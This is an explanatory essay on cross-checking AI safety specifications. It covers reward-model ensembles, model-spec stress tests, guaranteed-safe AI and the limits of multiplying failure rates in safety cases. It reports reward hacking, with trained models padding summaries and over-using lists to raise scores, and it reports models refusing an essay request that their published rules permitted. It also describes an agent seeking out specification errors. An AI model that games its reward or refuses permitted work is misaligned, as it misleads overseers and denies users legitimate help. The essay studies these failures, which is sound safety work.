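*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The agent then plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations. This could help with cases no author thought of. For example, an agent might be cautious at a railway crossing even though every author wrote the same rule. But it would still need to know which actions are cautious there, and stopping isn't one of them.

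### Ensembles of learned reward models

Researchers have tested rules for combining specifications mostly on reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, and developers use its scores to train a language model. The language model can raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving its answers, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ.

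In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models with different random seeds, then trained each on human judgements five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

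Ensembles of five reward models helped. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the original system. The pick won 85.3 percent of the time with a single model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble whose members came from five different runs. Averaging the members' scores was usually among the best ways to combine them, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other methods.

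The ensembles did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues examined, because all the members rewarded them. A chatbot trained with an ensemble wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8 percent in the human-rated data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The members had different random seeds but were trained on the same human judgements, much like authors who work from the same source text. On outputs far from the training examples, they all made the same wrong predictions about what people would like.

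*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from training a model on school mathematics problems, with other models' evaluations as the reward. Using several evaluators gave a smoother reward than using one. But after long training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If *J* judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth

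*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. They estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.8.

They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are the same either way, so telling which is true requires evidence from outside the ensemble. For a specification, a client who judges traces provides such evidence.

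No combining rule solved this in the experiment. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10 percent of the problems, although 37 percent had at least one correct answer among the 32. Ranking answers by their lowest score, or by several more elaborate rules, worked about as well. Only 3 percent of the model's answers were correct, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

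Afrin and Shihab's theory is more reassuring about long searches. If very large errors are rare enough, the amount by which judges are expected to overrate the selected answer has an upper limit proportional to √(log *K*), where *K* is the number of candidates. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises that limit by only 41 percent. But a formula that omits a condition can break the assumption about rare errors, because it can approve a whole class of harmful runs, and the agent gets the full benefit as soon as it finds one.

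### Looking for faults in written rules for AI

Developers also write rules for AI models in ordinary language, and these rules have the same gaps and ambiguities as other requirements. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement among models to find these flaws. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as one for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the spread of the scores measured the disagreement.

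They then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules, with three other models as judges. When the five models disagreed strongly, the judges found, by majority vote, a problem with all five answers in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent when the five models disagreed little. If very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one example, helping the user conflicted with safety rules, and refusing conflicted with the instruction to assume good intentions.

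The five models are closer to readers than to authors writing separate specifications for a cross-check, and their disagreements suggest that a text has more than one reading. The judges also disagreed, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently, and each pair agreed on only about 70 percent of answers.

Sorting the disagreements by rule shows which rules need rewriting. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) does this for three models that labelled conversations using the same written definitions. The models disagreed 191 times. More than 30 of the disagreements were about role play aimed at real people, and more than 20 came from a conflict between a rule about slurs and an exception for education. An instruction to be conservative when labelling didn't settle such cases because the models interpreted it differently.

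Disagreement can also expose errors that passed earlier checks. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one model's wrong translation went unnoticed until the researchers tried a second model because of cost and got a different result.

In one case that Zhang and colleagues found, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal, because the rules also call for presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Whether the refusals or the rules should change is debatable, but a search for disagreement among the models would have missed the case. There could be many such cases. If requests with little disagreement were 14 times as common as those with strong disagreement, a problem rate of 0.7 percent in the first group would produce as many problems as a rate of 9.7 percent in the second.

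## What may be claimed in a safety argument

Somebody will probably want to cite a cross-check in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. How much agreement between the independently written specifications adds to that argument matters most when an AI system's safety depends on a formal specification.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of plans that depend on one. Each plan has three parts:

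- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Their definition allows a single specification, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, because an adequate specification is hard to write. With a set, the verifier could require a proof for every member. With a distribution, a developer might give the U version of the alarm formula a weight of 70 percent and the W version 30 percent, but neither a set nor a distribution helps if it leaves out the right formula.

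Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3, specifications that an AI writes and people audit part by part are at level 5, and comprehensive hand-written ones are at level 6. They also suggest using AI to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ, much like the search for a distinguishing trace. But they don't propose having different people write the same requirement separately, or claim that those people would make independent errors.

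They acknowledge that some requirements are very hard to formalize, such as that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Some critics doubt that anyone can specify and verify any non-trivial safety property of such systems. They ask, for instance, how one would write down that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Supporters concede that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach, but offer three replies for other systems:

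- A specification can be stricter than necessary, which is easier than defining exactly what is safe.
- The verifier may only need to prove that the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller can bring it to safety.
- Other approaches to AI safety also have to define what the AI should do, and people can at least read and challenge an explicit specification.

The first two reduce the author's work, but someone still has to decide which states are safe, and a stopped system isn't always safe. The third is a fair answer to people who prefer another approach, but it isn't evidence that a particular specification is right.

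### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on similar ideas. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said AI had advanced faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in funding a team to develop specialized AI for the work. ARIA decided to expand the programme's mathematical tools instead.

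A second programme thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million moved to the tools. She also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The new thesis gives specifications more prominence. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore seeks tools that help people express what they want and that expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She does not list separately written specifications among the methods, but they would fit well, since a distinguishing trace is often an edge case.

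The programme also looks for ways to combine the preferences of the groups a specification affects. This is a separate problem from catching authoring errors. If a nurse wants the robot to wait for a reset and the site manager wants it to move once the siren stops, neither has made a mistake, and somebody with authority has to choose.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a calculation that someone might be tempted to apply to authors. If two redundant components each fail at most 1/*n* of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most 1/*n*² of the time. Their examples are a car that detects objects with different sensors and a group of models that screens for malicious inputs. The calculation is correct, and they state the condition of independence. But to use it for two specification authors, an assessor would have to accept all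 of the following:

- **The system goes wrong only if both authors are wrong.** This is true if the client settles every disagreement correctly. If the robot simply has to obey both formulas, it is true only of errors that allow too much.
- **Each formula is wrong about at most one run in *n*.** To show this, somebody needs trusted verdicts on a sample of runs like those the robot will meet.
- **One author's error doesn't make the other's more likely.** A shared source text, glossary or training can break this condition, and so can the fact that some situations are harder than others.
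- **The error rates stay the same in use.** They won't if the robot is controlled by an agent that gains from errors and seeks them out.

Suppose each author is wrong on one run in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one run in a million. If the second author shares just 2 percent of the first one's errors, as in an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs, both are wrong on one run in 50,000. If the second shares 42 percent, as in the earlier example with ten hard situations, both are wrong on about one run in 2,400.

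### Why testing cannot establish independence

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains why testing for independence at very low failure rates cannot fill this gap. Suppose an aircraft system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

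Combining several versions of a program seems to offer a way round this, but the calculation depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions vote once a second, and each fails on one execution in a million. The vote can fail only if at least two versions fail together. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per execution, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers can measure a rate of one in a million in a few weeks and calculate the vote's failure rate from it. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

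Even a long test without joint failures can't show that versions are independent at the failure rates a life-critical system needs. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that a pair fails together once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300. An experiment can still show that versions are dependent if they fail together often enough.

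Comparing two LTL formulas needs no sampling, but measuring the errors they share does, because the client has to judge runs on which the formulas agree. If the client judges about 3,000 random runs and finds no error, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that a formula is wrong about fewer than one run in a thousand. At a minute per run, this takes 50 hours. Showing the same for one run in a million takes about three million runs, or nearly six years without a break. Multiplying two one-in-a-thousand bounds to reach one in a million would avoid most of this work, but it assumes that the formulas' errors are independent.

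### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England did this for its protection software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examine how much confidence a second leg adds.

One leg of the safety argument is a proof that a program implements its formal specification. This leg assumes that the specification correctly captures the informal requirements. If engineers conservatively treat the leg's conclusion as false whenever this assumption is false, they can't be more confident in the conclusion than in the assumption.

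The other leg of the argument is testing. If a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, engineers can be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. If they are only 99 percent sure that the tests resemble real use, their doubt about the claim can rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent. More tests of the same kind can't guarantee that this doubt falls below 1 percent, because they don't make engineers any surer that the tests are realistic.

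Two legs of a safety argument that each justify 90 percent confidence would together justify 99 percent if they were independent, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think this is unlikely in practice. Littlewood and Wright (2007) model one reason in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. Testers use an oracle to decide whether an output is right, and anyone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg still cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. Under other assumptions, adding a second leg with entirely favourable evidence left less confidence than the first leg alone. Littlewood and Wright don't know whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

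Two authors who work from one source text are like two legs that share an assumption. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the text misstates what the client wants. If the text is right, each author still has a 10 percent chance of getting the requirement wrong, independently of the other. Then:

- with one author, the chance that the final formula is wrong is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5 percent;
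- with two authors and a client who settles every disagreement correctly, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6 percent;
- with any number of authors, it is at least 5 percent.

Getting below 5 percent requires evidence that doesn't come from the text of the requirement. For instance, people who work beside the robot could judge its runs without having read the requirement.

A safety case for an AI system also needs many other claims to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a cyber misuse case and conjectures that high confidence in even the most basic claims would be very hard to reach. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 95 percent certain, the whole case is about 60 percent certain. The paper suggests that diverse sub-arguments might help. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a systematic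 way to calculate confidence in such arguments, but somebody still has to estimate figures like the 95 percent above.

### How regulators have credited diversity

When digital systems began to replace analogue ones in nuclear plants, regulators had to decide how far to rely on separately written software. According to the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated software design errors as a credible cause of common-mode failures. If such an error could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of protection. Under the Commission's 1996 guidelines, two digital systems were different enough if they performed different functions, or if they performed the same function but came from different vendors.

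The National Research Council committee endorsed using different functions but rejected relying on different vendors. It held that using different teams, languages or vendors does not show whether failures are independent. One of its examples is the integral of √(x + 1/x − 2) from 0 to 1, which equals 4/3. Four mathematics packages gave −4/3, although their developers worked separately in different programming languages. The expression under the root is the square of √x − 1/√x, which is negative between 0 and 1, so anyone who cancels the square and the root without checking the sign gets −4/3. A fifth package gave the right answer, so comparing all five would have exposed the error.

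The US Federal Aviation Administration noted in its guidance that the protection from dissimilar versions usually cannot be measured, and that developers usually add them after meeting the normal verification objectives. A developer who wanted to do less of the normal verification because of dissimilar versions had to justify the reduction. The same rule would suit specifications, with cross-checking added to review, hazard analysis and testing.

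For the robot, a different function might be a pressure-sensitive bumper that cuts the motors when it touches a person. The bumper can't reveal a mistake in the alarm formula, but it may protect someone when the formula is wrong, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the alarm sentence.

### Two claims about the alarm requirement

An indefensible claim might read:

> Two independent experts formalized the alarm requirement. Each is wrong about fewer than one run in a thousand, and their formulas agree. The probability that the alarm rule is wrong is therefore below one in a million.

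Nobody measured the experts' error rates, and "independent" means only that they worked separately. The last sentence also confuses the probability that the formula is wrong with the probability that it misclassifies a given run. A formula that misclassifies only one run in a million is still wrong, and an agent may find that run.

A defensible claim is longer and has no such number:

> Two engineers formalized version 3 of the alarm requirement without contacting each other, using the same glossary. The client settled all seven disagreements between their formulas. Under the listed assumptions about the site, two programs then found no run on which the corrected formulas differ. The client also agreed with the formulas' verdicts on 40 further runs, some of them on the railway crossing. A safety engineer who wrote neither formula checked the source text, the glossary and every answer that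 both authors received. These checks give us more confidence in the agreed formula than in either first draft. We don't claim that the authors' errors were independent, or that the formula covers every hazard. We will repeat the checks if the text, the glossary, the site or the robot's controller changes.

This claim can be true even if the formula is wrong. Suppose the agreed formula is

G (alarm implies ((still or onCrossing) W reset))

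The specification lets the robot leave the crossing after an alarm, but doesn't require it to. If none of the 40 runs showed a robot waiting on the rails, the client may not have noticed. An assessor who can read the list of runs might spot the gap.

The claim also covers only the formula. The developer still needs a separate argument that the trained controller obeys it, and that the world model behind any proof is accurate enough. For the formula itself, an assessor should ask for these records:

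| Record | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the source text and glossary, with dates | Whether both authors worked from the same text, and who checked it |
| Both first drafts, dated before the comparison | Whether there really were two versions |
| The authors' training, employers and software, including any language models | What else they may have shared |
| All questions and answers, and who received them | Whether a wrong answer could have reached both authors |
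| The comparison files, assumptions and program versions | Whether a new comparison gives the same result |
| Each distinguishing trace, the client's verdict and the cause of the disagreement | Whether the client decided, and whether the authors fixed similar mistakes elsewhere |
| The runs the client judged after the formulas agreed, and who chose them | Which situations nobody looked at |
| The hazard list and its sources | Whether anyone looked for cases outside the text |

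The assessor should be suspicious if the first drafts of a long specification have no disagreements. Suppose one pair of authors in ten secretly starts from the same draft, perhaps one from a language model, and then never disagrees. If only one in a hundred of the other pairs has no disagreements, about 92 percent of the pairs with none started from the same draft.
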